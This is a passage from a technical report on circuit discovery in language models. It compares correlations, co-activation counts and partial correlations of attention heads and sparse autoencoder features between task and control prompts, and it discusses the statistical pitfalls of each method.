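Centring within each template, as described earlier, removes the variation due to the template. It does not remove variation due to any names or objects that prompts from different templates share. Centring also reduces the degrees of freedom. With 15 templates and $n=100$, $n-3$ becomes $n-17$, or 83 instead of 97.

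Treating tokens as independent samples causes a bigger error. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) correlates neurons over the successive tokens of a single text. This is harmless there because the correlations are used as input to a model that predicts performance, not to test significance. But counting 100 prompts of 14 tokens as 1,400 independent samples would give a $z$ of 13 for correlations of 0.6 and 0.2.

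The normality assumption fails most obviously for components that are usually inactive, as most sparse features are. Suppose two features are each active on two of the 100 prompts in each set, always at the same strength. They share one active prompt in the task set and none in the control set. The correlations are 0.49 and −0.02, so $z$ is 3.9. If the data were normal, a value this far from zero would occur by chance about once in 9,000 comparisons. But two features that fire independently share exactly one prompt about 4% of the time. Long tails cause similar problems in data that are not sparse. *CorSig*, a paper on correlations between genes, reports spuriously large correlations and many false positives in simulated long-tailed data.

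Spearman's correlation reduces the influence of extreme values by replacing each activation with its rank among the prompts and taking the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The variance of the transformed value becomes $1.06/(n-3)$, which lowers $z$ by only 3%. For normal data, ranking turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.48, while Xu's ±1 coding turns it into 0.33. But ranking doesn't help with the two sparse features. Their inactive prompts all tie, so there are only two different ranks, and the correlation is still 0.49.

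Bodwin and colleagues instead estimate the variance from the data, without assuming normality. For a single pair, their estimate reduces to

$$V = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(u_p v_p - r\,\frac{u_p^2+v_p^2}{2}\right)^2$$

where $u_p$ and $v_p$ are the two activations on prompt $p$, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is then $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{V_1+V_2}$. For the two sparse features it is 1.6 instead of 3.9, because the prompt that creates the correlation also contributes most of the variance. The method still requires independent samples, and it is only exact in the limit of large ones.

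The bootstrap can deal with both problems. The experimenter draws 100 prompts with replacement from the task prompts, does the same for the controls, and recomputes the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. In the sparse example, 37% of the resampled task sets leave out the one shared prompt, so the interval extends down to about zero.

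If prompts share a template, one resamples whole templates. For their effects, Mohapatra and Bassett similarly drew 10,000 resamples of groups of prompts that had the same names for A, B and C. These intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few groups, such as 15 templates.

The bootstrap can also check the formula. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses 17 data points with outliers and a correlation of 0.49. Normal theory gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.79, but the bootstrap gives −0.19 to 0.87. With 10,296 pairs, one could apply the formula to all of them and bootstrap only those with high scores, though this would miss any pair that the formula had wrongly scored low.

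### When the variance changes but the connection does not

Even with a perfect test, a change in correlation need not mean a change in the connection. Suppose component $y$ copies component $x$ and adds unrelated variation $e$ with a variance of 1, so that $y = x + e$. If $x$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

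The correlation is 0.71 when $x$ has a variance of 1 and 0.89 when $x$ has a variance of 4. With 100 prompts in each set, this difference gives a $z$ of 3.9, although $y$ copies $x$ in the same way in both sets.

The obvious alternatives are the covariance, which skips the division by the standard deviations, and the regression slope, which is the average change in one component per unit change in the other:

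| Situation | Correlation | Covariance | Slope of $y$ on $x$ | Slope of $x$ on $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $y = x + e$, both variances 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| variance of $x$ rises to 4 | 0.89 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| variance of $e$ rises to 4 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| connection doubles, $y = 2x + e$ | 0.89 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Doubling the strength of the connection and quadrupling the variance of $x$ produce the same correlation. Covariance is unaffected by the noise but is even more sensitive than correlation to the variance of $x$. Of the three measures, only the regression slope of $y$ on $x$ depends on the connection alone.

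Using that slope requires knowing which component feeds the other. For heads in different layers, only the earlier head can feed the later one. The slope is also misleading if $x$ contains variation that doesn't affect $y$, which is likely when $x$ is a one-number summary of a 768-number vector. For example, if $x$ is the sum of a part that $y$ copies and an unrelated part, each with variance 1, the slope is 0.5. If the variance of the copied part alone grows to 4, the slope rises to 0.8, although the connection hasn't changed. Two heads that aren't connected but take input from the same earlier head will usually have a nonzero slope too.

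Mohapatra and Bassett's measurements are slopes too, but they changed the earlier head themselves, so a shared input can't explain the response. They also used the same unit of change for both questions. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the effect of one head on another more than doubled, from 0.0107 on one question to 0.0238 on the other. The model's weights were the same, but one head's effect on another also depends on the attention patterns and the components in between, which vary with the prompt.

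Duff, Makin and colleagues (2018), in *Disambiguating brain functional connectivity*, developed a test for the variance problem in brain scans. If unrelated signal raises the standard deviations of two regions, their correlation falls in proportion:

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}{\sigma'_x\,\sigma'_y}$$

where the primes mark the new standard deviations. A 20% increase in both takes a correlation of 0.58 down to 0.40. Adding a signal shared by both regions usually raises the correlation instead. From the observed variances, the test works out which correlations the addition of some signal could have produced, and checks whether the new correlation is among them.

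Duff and colleagues compared brain activity at rest with activity while people watched moving shapes or tapped their fingers. Added signal could explain most of the significant changes in correlation. An exception was the cerebellum, whose correlation with motor regions rose during tapping by more than the variances allowed. But the test rules out little, because if a correlation starts at 0.58 and both standard deviations rise by 20%, added signal could explain almost any new correlation between about 0 and 0.86. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that added signal caused the changes it could explain.

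This problem may matter less for finding circuits than for studying brains. A neuroscientist usually wants to know whether the coupling between two regions has changed, while someone looking for a circuit wants to know which connections the model uses on the task. A connection that carries more varied information on task prompts is a reasonable candidate even if its strength never changes. A change in unrelated variation is a bigger problem. The extra person in the three-name controls could add variation to a head's output and lower its correlations on those prompts, which would make many pairs look task-specific.

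A real change in one connection can also have its largest effect on the correlation between a different pair of regions. Novelli, Friston and Razi (2024), in *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, simulated three brain regions in which region 1 affects regions 2 and 3, and region 2 also affects region 3. They increased only the connection from region 1 to region 2. The correlation between those two regions rose by 0.51, but the one between regions 2 and 3 rose by 0.78. Ranking pairs by their correlation difference would therefore have put regions 2 and 3 first, even though the connection between them had not changed.

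It takes almost no compute to calculate each component's standard deviation on both sets of prompts and the slope for each selected pair. If a pair's correlation rises while its slope stays the same, a change in variance probably explains the rise.

### Components that do the same work every time

The method's most serious weakness, mentioned in the first section, is that it misses components that do the same necessary work on every task prompt. If a head outputs exactly 5 each time, its correlation with any other component has a zero denominator and is undefined, so the head cannot appear in any edge.

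Real outputs usually vary a little, which can be more misleading. In the earlier example, $y = x + e$, suppose $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 on the controls but only 0.1 on the task prompts, because the component does nearly the same thing on every task prompt. The correlation is then 0.71 on the controls and 0.10 on the task. With 100 prompts in each set, $z$ is −5.4, so the link appears to weaken on the prompts where the model always uses it. A strongly negative score may therefore mean that one component has become almost constant, which should be checked before the pair is discarded.

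The standard genomics practice of removing genes that vary little makes this worse. McKenzie and colleagues let users apply this filter before the analysis. *Integration of meta-analysis, machine learning and systems biology approach*, a study of drought in poplar trees, applied it too and kept 30,865 genes. The filter makes sense for genes because a weakly varying measurement may be mostly noise. But an experimenter reads a network's activations directly, and a constant activation can be a necessary part of the computation. The simulation by McKenzie and colleagues doesn't test whether the filter removes genes whose correlations changed. It included 100 steadily active "housekeeping" genes, but every pair with a changed correlation came from genes that varied a lot.

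Pooling the task and control prompts would give such a head some variance, since it is active on one set and not the other. But pooling creates the same false correlations as mixing templates. Two unrelated components whose averages both shift by five standard deviations between the two sets would correlate at 0.86. Pooling therefore amounts to testing which components switch on during the task, which is simpler to do by comparing their averages directly.

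A better remedy is to choose a summary that varies with the content of the head's output. If a name mover always copies the correct name, the projection of its output onto that name's direction is nearly constant. Suppose instead that the prompts use only Mary and John, each correct half the time, and the experimenter projects the output onto the direction that favours "Mary" over "John". The projection is then positive on half the prompts and negative on the other half. The head can now correlate with other heads, but it will correlate with every head that carries information about the answer.

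Ablation can also miss a head whose output is constant across the task prompts, because replacing that output with its average over those prompts changes nothing. Ablation can detect the head only if it replaces the output with zero or with an average over prompts on which the head behaves differently, such as the three-name sentences.

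## Counting sparse features that are active together

The usual theory of correlations works poorly for sparse features, because most of them are inactive on most prompts. It is often simpler to count the prompts on which two features are both active and check whether that count is higher on the task.

### From an activation to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature values $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

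$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_E(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either inactive (zero) or has a positive value. Feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$, and the rebuilt vector is a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. Training adjusts the matrix $W_E$, the constants and the directions to minimise

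$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied GPT-2 small autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 features. As the autoencoders grew, the average number of active features per token levelled off at about 30, which is roughly one in 800 for an autoencoder with 24,576 features. To reduce noise, they treated a feature as active only if its value exceeded 1.5.

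After this step each token has a short list of active features, and joint activity is the number of lists that contain both features in a pair. The experimenter still has to choose the unit of text to count over, such as a token or a whole prompt. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) marks a feature as present in a sentence if its value on any token passes a cutoff, then builds counts for paragraphs and chapters from the sentences. For indirect object identification (IOI), counting by token would miss a link between a feature active at the second "John" and one active at the final "to". Counting by prompt would include that link, but also many pairs that merely appear in the same sentence.

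The same counts may also work without an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Suppose that, out of $n$ prompts, feature $i$ is active on $n_i$, feature $j$ on $n_j$, and both on $n_{ij}$. Their co-occurrence frequency is $n_{ij}/n$. If the features were independent, they would be active together on about $n_i n_j/n$ prompts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed count with this expected one:

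$$\text{PMI}_{ij} = \log_2 \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i n_j / n}$$

A PMI of 0 means that the features are active together as often as chance predicts, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often. Here is an invented pair, with 100 prompts in each set:

| | Control prompts | Task prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First feature active | 20 | 40 |
| Second feature active | 30 | 40 |
| Both active | 6 | 32 |
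| Both active, if independent | 6 | 16 |
| PMI | 0 | 1 |

The joint count is 5.3 times higher on the task. Each feature is active more often, which raises the expected count from 6 to 16, a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the features being active together more often than their separate frequencies predict, and only this factor changes the PMI.

Clarke and colleagues compared observed co-occurrence with the same expectation, but scored pairs by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. For the pair in the table, counting prompts instead of tokens, the similarity rises from 6/44 = 0.14 to 32/48 = 0.67.

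Unlike PMI and correlation differences, raw counts can pick up components that behave the same way on every task prompt. If two features are active on all 100 task prompts and on none of the controls, their joint count rises from 0 to 100. Their PMI on the task is 0, because two features that are always active coincide exactly as often as chance predicts. But counting would also pick up two features that become active on the task for unrelated reasons.

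### Codes for attention heads

O'Neill and Bui came closest to the method this report describes, because they counted joint activity separately on task and control prompts and looked for what appeared only on the task. Their third task, besides IOI and the greater-than task about years, is completing the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument. The controls for this docstring task use random argument names, so that no continuation is correct. The procedure runs as follows:

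1. Record the output of every head on 250 task prompts and 250 controls, averaged over the tokens of each prompt.
2. Train one autoencoder on the head outputs from only ten of these prompts. It has 200 features, fewer than the 768 numbers in a head's output, so it compresses the outputs.
3. For every head and prompt, keep only the number of the most active feature. O'Neill and Bui call this number the head's code.
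4. Score each head by how many different codes it uses on the task prompts but never on the controls.
5. Score each pair of heads from the combinations of codes that occur on the task prompts but never on the controls.

For heads $g$ and $h$, let $C^{+}_{gh}(a,b)$ be the number of task prompts on which $g$ has code $a$ and $h$ has code $b$, and let $C^{-}_{gh}(a,b)$ be the same count on the controls. The score of the pair is

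$$U_{gh} = \sum_{a,b\,:\;C^{-}_{gh}(a,b)=0} C^{+}_{gh}(a,b)$$

In principle, this can detect a link that doesn't show up in single heads. Suppose one head has the codes 7, 7, 2, 2 on four task prompts and the same codes on four control prompts, while another has 3, 3, 5, 5 on the task prompts and 5, 5, 3, 3 on the controls. Neither head has a code that appears only on the task prompts, so each scores zero alone. But the combinations (7, 3) and (2, 5) never occur on the controls, so the pair scores 4.

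$U$ also rises when only one head changes. If a head uses the same new code on all 250 task prompts, every combination that includes it is new, so the head gets the maximum score of 250 with each of the 143 other heads. PMI would be 0 for these pairs, because a code that never varies carries no information about another head's code. $U$ also excludes any combination that occurs even once on the controls. A combination that occurs 200 times on the task and once on the controls adds nothing, while one that occurs three times on the task and never on the controls adds 3.

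O'Neill and Bui then score each head by ranking all pairs by $U$, keeping the top share, and counting how often the head appears among them. This share is half in the main text but a quarter in the caption to the detailed results. Half of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs is 5,148, far too many to read as a circuit. The method never outputs a list of edges. In their circuit diagrams, O'Neill and Bui by default connect every selected head to every selected head in the next layer.

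### Do pairs predict the circuit better than single heads?

To score the method, O'Neill and Bui compared its ranking of heads with circuits that other researchers had found by intervention. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random head from one of these circuits ranks above a random head outside it. Ranking the heads at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

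| Task | Single heads, fixed settings | Pairs, fixed settings | Single heads, tuned | Pairs, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.863 |
| Greater-than | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.963 |
| Docstring | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.945 | 0.974 |

With fixed settings, pairs do better than single heads only on the greater-than task, and the gap of 0.024 is smaller than the standard deviation of the single-head score across runs (0.058). After tuning, pairs do better on all three tasks, but tuning means searching for the settings that best match the reference circuit, which is impossible when the circuit is unknown. So there is little evidence here that joint activity adds information beyond the activity of single heads.

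O'Neill and Bui compared their scores with three earlier methods: the automated search of Conmy and colleagues, a method that learns which components it can mask, and one that ranks heads by gradients. With fixed settings, the single-head score beat all three on IOI and greater-than, where the best earlier results were 0.797 and 0.811, but not on the docstring task, where the best was 0.941. The pair score beat the best earlier edge-level result on IOI by only 0.004. This last comparison is loose because the automated search tests an edge by ablating the connection, while O'Neill and Bui only rank heads.

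A much simpler baseline also comes close. It ranks heads by the size of the difference between their average output on the task prompts and on the controls. With ten examples it did worse than the codes, but with about 500 it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, so the change in average output contains most of the signal for those two tasks. On the docstring task, it did worse with more examples.

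The choice of controls affected the results too. For the greater-than task they tried five kinds:

- an ending century that no later year can complete, as in their main experiments;
- a starting year that ends in 01;
- random letters in place of the starting year's last two digits;
- unrelated sentences;
- ordinary task sentences with different years.

The impossible century gave the highest AUC, and unrelated sentences gave a considerably lower one. Adding random web text to the autoencoder's training data also lowered the score on IOI. These results support using closely matched controls, but O'Neill and Bui could compare the options only because they already knew the circuit.

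The same applies to the threshold. O'Neill and Bui passed each head's number of new codes through a softmax, which exponentiates the counts and divides each result by the sum of the results. They then looked for the cutoff that best balanced finding the reference heads and avoiding others. The best cutoffs were about $6\times10^{-16}$ for IOI, $2\times10^{-15}$ for greater-than and $10^{-7}$ for docstring. If one head has clearly more new codes than the rest, these cutoffs keep every head with at most 35, 34 or 16 fewer new codes than that head, respectively. They suggest that one threshold might suit any circuit, since the values for IOI and greater-than nearly agree, but the docstring value doesn't fit.

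Even at the best threshold, the method selects too many heads. It selected 40 for IOI, compared with 26 in the reference circuit, and 29 for greater-than, compared with 9. The IOI selection included both negative name movers and previous token head 2.2, which the automated search had found only at thresholds that also included many extra heads. When O'Neill and Bui replaced the outputs of all heads outside this selection with their outputs on corrupted prompts, the logit difference was 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model and 4.11 for the reference circuit. This result supports the selection as a whole but does not test any particular pair of heads.

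Training the autoencoder takes only 5 to 10 text examples per task, which the abstract gives as the requirement for the whole method. Training on more examples lowered the AUC on IOI and greater-than. Ten examples were also enough for the separate step of counting the codes on IOI and docstring, but greater-than needed all 250 task prompts and 250 controls, possibly because its answers range over a hundred two-digit numbers. The whole procedure takes seconds on GPT-2 small, compared with hours for the automated search.

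### Networks built from single prompts

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, worked with features instead of heads and used no control prompts. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts that give three examples and then ask for a fourth, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia followed by "The capital city of China is". They took 16,384 features per layer from existing autoencoders. For each prompt, they kept the features that ranked among the five most active in their layer on at least one token. They then linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.

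With such sparse data, this correlation behaves much like a count. If two features are both active on the token "China" and nowhere else, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one activates. If one of them is equally active on a second token of a 30-token prompt, the correlation drops to 0.69 and the edge disappears. An edge therefore mostly means that two features are active on the same tokens. This is weak evidence of a computation, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, and a feature in each may simply respond to the same information.

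Deng and colleagues then removed every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. The remaining features formed separate groups of linked features, which they call components. We call them modules here to avoid confusion with heads and neurons.

This filter replaces a control set. A feature that responds to full stops or common grammar would also be active on control prompts, so removing it has much the same effect as subtracting its control activity. The filter also limits the joint counts, because two features that are each active on at most 1% of tokens can be active together on at most 1% of tokens. If both are active on a prompt, that is unusual compared with ordinary text.

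But the filter evaluates each feature separately and doesn't test whether a link between features is specific to the task. Two features in neighbouring layers that respond to "China" pass it easily, even if they are active together wherever China comes up. The main China modules from the capital and currency prompts were identical, so using the currency prompts as controls for the capital prompts would have cancelled the China module. Deng and colleagues wanted this stability because they were looking for modules for concepts that recur across questions. Someone looking for the circuit that recalls capitals would want modules that differ between the two sets of prompts.

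The filter can also discard features the task needs. In preliminary experiments, ablating the frequently active features made the model's output incoherent.

### Ablating and amplifying the modules

When Deng and colleagues set the features in a module to zero, two or three modules per prompt usually had a much larger effect than the others. They chose, partly by hand, modules to represent each country and each relation, such as "capital of". For the country questions, they defined a country's module as the features shared across all its relations, and a relation's module as the features shared across all countries.

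Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Without the China module, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so it still named a capital, but not China's. Without the capital module, the top tokens were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%. Most country modules start in the first layer, while the relation modules are mainly in later layers.

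Deng and colleagues also ablated the modules for what the prompt asked and amplified others, to see whether the model would answer a different question. For example, replacing China with Nigeria in a question about language should give "English". They tested 10 countries with three relations, 11 words translated into three languages, and 8 verbs with five transformations. The share of successes was:

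| Task | Country or word changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, changing only the most influential feature of each module succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time, so grouping features helps, although one feature accounts for most of the effect. Gemma 2 9B gave similar results to the smaller model on the country questions. The method failed completely when the new relation was a synonym, an antonym or a past tense. Ablating the verb modules cut accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, which suggests that these modules contain features the model needs for other purposes.

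These percentages are somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that gave the most successes on the same tests. For changing the country, success was 87% at a strength of 0.05, 96% at 0.10 and 54% at 0.20. The interventions also change whole modules at once, so they show that some of the features matter to the answer, but not that any link between two features carries information.

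### When a count is too small

Two features that are rarely active can have a high PMI by chance. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features, each active on one task prompt out of 100 and one control prompt out of 100, chosen at random. Of the 499,500 pairs of features, about 4,900 will be active together on a task prompt but not on a control prompt. Each of these pairs has a PMI of $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ on the task, while the pair in the table has a PMI of 1, so a ranking by PMI would put the chance pairs first. Ranking by raw counts avoids this, but it gives high ranks to features that are active on almost every prompt.

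Requiring a minimum joint count, such as five, removes these accidents, but it also removes any real link between features that are active together on fewer than five prompts. Collecting more prompts helps, but slowly. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of prompts will both be active on an average of one prompt in 10,000, so ten coincidences would be expected in 100,000 prompts. Clarke and colleagues used about two million tokens of ordinary text, in which such a pair would coincide about 200 times. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI sentences, but these share templates, so they are equivalent to fewer independent prompts.

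### When one concept has several features

Two features may also be active together because the autoencoder represents one concept with both. In GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of eight features for the days of the week, one for each day and an eighth linked to the others. On its own, the eighth seems to be another Tuesday feature. In combination with the others, it marks a day with no space before it, so the model's token for "Monday" without a space activates both the Monday feature and the eighth. The edge between them reflects how the autoencoder encodes a single token.

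They attribute most such clusters either to this kind of composition or to ambiguity. The word "how", for instance, can activate several features at once when a sentence could be either a question or a statement. In both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, co-occurrence was less common in larger autoencoders. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small autoencoder might have to represent a red circle with one feature for "red" and another for "circle", while a larger one could have a single feature for "red circle". The edge between "red" and "circle" would then exist only in the smaller autoencoder.

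Whether such a pair looks specific to the task depends on the statistic. Suppose two features always encode the same concept together, and the concept appears on 50 of 100 task prompts but only 5 of 100 controls. From controls to task prompts, the joint count rises by 45, which looks like a strong task edge. The PMI falls from 4.3 to 1, because features that are active more often are more likely to coincide by chance. If we record each feature as on or off, their correlation is 1 in both sets, so only the correlation difference is 0, which correctly reflects that the relation between the features hasn't changed.

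A larger autoencoder can also cause problems by replacing one feature with several more selective ones, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls splitting. If a feature for names splits into one for each name, the features for "Mary" and "John" will be active together on every prompt that mentions both. Counting by prompt then creates an edge between the two features, which counting by token avoids.

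Absorption has the opposite effect and hides a real co-occurrence. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S and a feature for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the autoencoder can include the first-letter information in the "short" feature and leave the other inactive. This lowers the training penalty on total activity. Suppose the two concepts have orthogonal unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$. Reconstructing $w_1 + w_2$ from two features takes a value of 1 for each, a total activity of 2. A single unit-length feature along $w_1 + w_2$ gives the same reconstruction with a value of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

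Absorption severely distorts the counts. If the first concept is present on a quarter of inputs, and the second appears only with it, their true PMI is $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$. After complete absorption, the two features are never active together, so the joint count is zero and the PMI is minus infinity. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, average absorption rates reach about 0.35 and rise with the number of features. A larger autoencoder may therefore remove some misleading edges while hiding some real ones.

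The strongest links between concepts may never appear as edges. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) argues that its training algorithm cannot recover two concepts as separate features if they occur together too often in the training data. Two concepts that are almost always active together may then become a single feature, so there would be no co-activation between them to count.

Experimenters can check these links by repeating the counts with autoencoders of several sizes. A link that appears at only one size is probably an artifact of the autoencoder. The features won't match one to one across sizes, so the experimenter has to compare what they respond to.

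## Separating direct links from shared inputs

Two heads can have a large and precisely measured correlation difference even though neither affects the other. The usual reason is a third component that feeds both. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, which are not connected, and rescale all three activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A correlates at 0.8 with each of the others on the task prompts, then

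$$B = 0.8A + e_B, \qquad C = 0.8A + e_C$$

where $e_B$ and $e_C$ are unrelated to A and to each other. B and C have only the term 0.8A in common, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If A correlates at 0.2 with each on the control prompts, B and C correlate there at 0.04. Their correlation difference is 0.60, exactly the same as for the two real links (0.8 − 0.2). With 100 prompts in each set, $z$ is 5.0 for the false edge and 6.2 for the real ones, so no sensible threshold would separate them.

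The number of false edges grows quickly as A feeds more heads. If it feeds ten in this way, there are 10 real links and 45 false ones. The IOI circuit contains this pattern, since the S-inhibition heads all feed the name movers. False edges between name movers would have little effect on a list of the circuit's heads, but they would make a diagram of the connections wrong. False edges can also add heads that read from the circuit without contributing to the answer.

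### Partial correlation and the differential network

The partial correlation of B and C given A measures what the two have in common apart from A. One predicts B from A with a straight line, does the same for C, and correlates the prediction errors. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{BC\cdot A} = \frac{r_{BC} - r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}}$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 on the task prompts and 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 on the controls, so the false edge disappears. The real link between A and B remains when we condition on C, with a partial correlation of 0.62 on the task and 0.20 on the controls. The same calculation removes indirect links along a chain. If A feeds B and B feeds C, the correlation between A and C is zero once we condition on B.

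To condition on all the other components at once, one inverts the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inverse $\Omega$, also called the precision matrix, gives every partial correlation directly:

$$\rho_{ij} = -\frac{\omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\omega_{ii}\,\omega_{jj}}}$$

As Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Graphical Models for Functional Connectivity Analysis*, explain, if the data are normally distributed, a zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. (For components recorded as on or off, the couplings of a pairwise Ising model play a similar role.) For heads A, B and C, in that order, the two inverses are

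$$\Omega^{\text{task}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.56 & -2.22 & -2.22\\ -2.22 & 2.78 & 0\\ -2.22 & 0 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega^{\text{control}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.08 & -0.21 & -0.21\\ -0.21 & 1.04 & 0\\ -0.21 & 0 & 1.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Differential Network Analysis via the Lasso Penalized D-Trace Loss* (2015), a paper on gene networks, defines the differential network as the difference between two such matrices. Here the entries for A–B and A–C change by −2.01 and the entry for B–C stays at 0, so the differential network contains only the real links. (The change is negative because of the minus sign in the formula for $\rho_{ij}$.)

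Subtracting inverse covariances also solves part of the variance problem described earlier. If $y = bx + e$, the inverse covariance entry for $x$ and $y$ is $-b/\operatorname{var}(e)$, which does not depend on the variance of $x$. In the earlier example, raising that variance from 1 to 4 increased the correlation, but this entry stays at −1. If the variance of $e$ rises to 4 instead, the entry changes to −0.25, and the differential network shows an edge even though $b$ has not changed. Subtracting partial correlations would not avoid either problem, because with only two components the partial correlation equals the ordinary correlation.

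Studies that build networks from a model's activations have mostly used ordinary correlations. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) lists partial correlation as an option but uses Pearson correlation, partly because it takes little enough computation to use on large models. Huang and colleagues compute canonical correlations between two heads at a time, so their graphs can also contain edges that come from shared inputs.

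### How many prompts this takes

An ordinary correlation between two heads uses only their two columns of the activation table. A partial correlation that controls for every other head in GPT-2 small also uses the remaining 142. 100 prompts are too few to compute it, because 100 rows cannot determine the inverse of a 144 × 144 covariance matrix. With a larger number of prompts $n$, the variance of the Fisher-transformed partial correlation is about $1/(n-3-142)$, compared with $1/(n-3)$ for an ordinary correlation. Matching the precision of an ordinary correlation from 100 prompts therefore takes 242 prompts.

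That is close to a best case, since partial correlations also tend to be smaller than ordinary ones and so are harder to tell from zero. In *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025) simulated networks of 100 brain regions and compared the estimated connection strengths with the true ones. With 250 observations, estimates from ordinary correlations had a correlation of 0.56 with the true strengths, compared with 0.38 for partial correlations. Averaging the estimates from 100 such samples raised these values to 0.63 and 0.95. The errors in the partial correlations were thus mostly noise, which more data reduces, while the ordinary correlations still showed links that did not exist.

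The number of observations at which partial correlation overtook ordinary correlation depended on the measurement noise. The two methods tied at 400 observations at the lowest noise level, while ordinary correlation was still slightly ahead at 1,000 at the highest. An experimenter reads a network's activations without measurement error, so the lowest noise level is the closest match. If the ratio of four observations per component carries over, reaching the tie with 144 heads would take nearly 600 prompts of each kind.

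However, reducing a head's output to one number acts much like measurement noise. Suppose the recorded number for A correlates at only 0.8 with the part of A's output that B and C read. A's recorded correlation with each then falls from 0.8 to 0.64, while B and C still correlate at 0.64. The partial correlation given the recorded A is now (0.64 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) = 0.39 on the task, compared with 0.01 on the controls. Much of the false edge therefore returns, and extra prompts won't remove it. If A is an MLP layer and the experimenter recorded only heads, the false edge returns in full because A can't be controlled for.

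Sparsity penalties reduce the amount of data needed. The best-known method, the graphical lasso, estimates the inverse covariance by minimising

$$-\log\det\Omega + \operatorname{tr}(S\Omega) + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}|\omega_{ij}|$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix measured from the data. The first two terms are small when $\Omega$ fits the data, and the third charges for every connection. Weak entries, which are mostly noise, go to exactly zero, and the remaining ones form a list of edges. A penalty on the squares of the entries (a ridge penalty) would shrink them all but set almost none to zero. Peterson and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by how well the fitted network predicted each region's activity in data left out of the fit. In their simulations with 250 observations, the graphical lasso scored 0.81, well above both alternatives. It beat ordinary correlation in every condition except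 the one with the least data and the most noise.

The penalty assumes that most pairs have no direct link, which was true of these simulated networks (about 9% of possible connections existed) but is doubtful for a transformer. A transformer component can feed many others, and *Beyond Data Samples* (2020) points out that hub genes, which also link to many others, keep an individual gene network from being fully sparse. If neither network is sparse, subtracting separate estimates of the two networks produces many false edges and misses many real ones, according to *Differential Network Analysis via the Lasso Penalized D-Trace Loss*.

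A way around this is to estimate the difference directly. If $\Delta = \Omega^{\text{task}} - \Omega^{\text{control}}$, multiplying out gives

$$\Sigma^{\text{control}}\,\Delta\,\Sigma^{\text{task}} = \Sigma^{\text{control}} - \Sigma^{\text{task}}$$

One can therefore search for a sparse $\Delta$ that nearly satisfies this equation, without inverting either covariance matrix. *Joint Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that this approach requires only the difference to be sparse. *A Fast Iterative Algorithm for High-dimensional Differential Network* (2019) reduces the computation to about the amount needed to calculate the two covariance matrices.

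A sparse difference is a plausible assumption when the controls are IOI sentences with the repeated name removed. It is less plausible when the controls are random web text, because nearly every relation between heads might change.

### CircuitLasso

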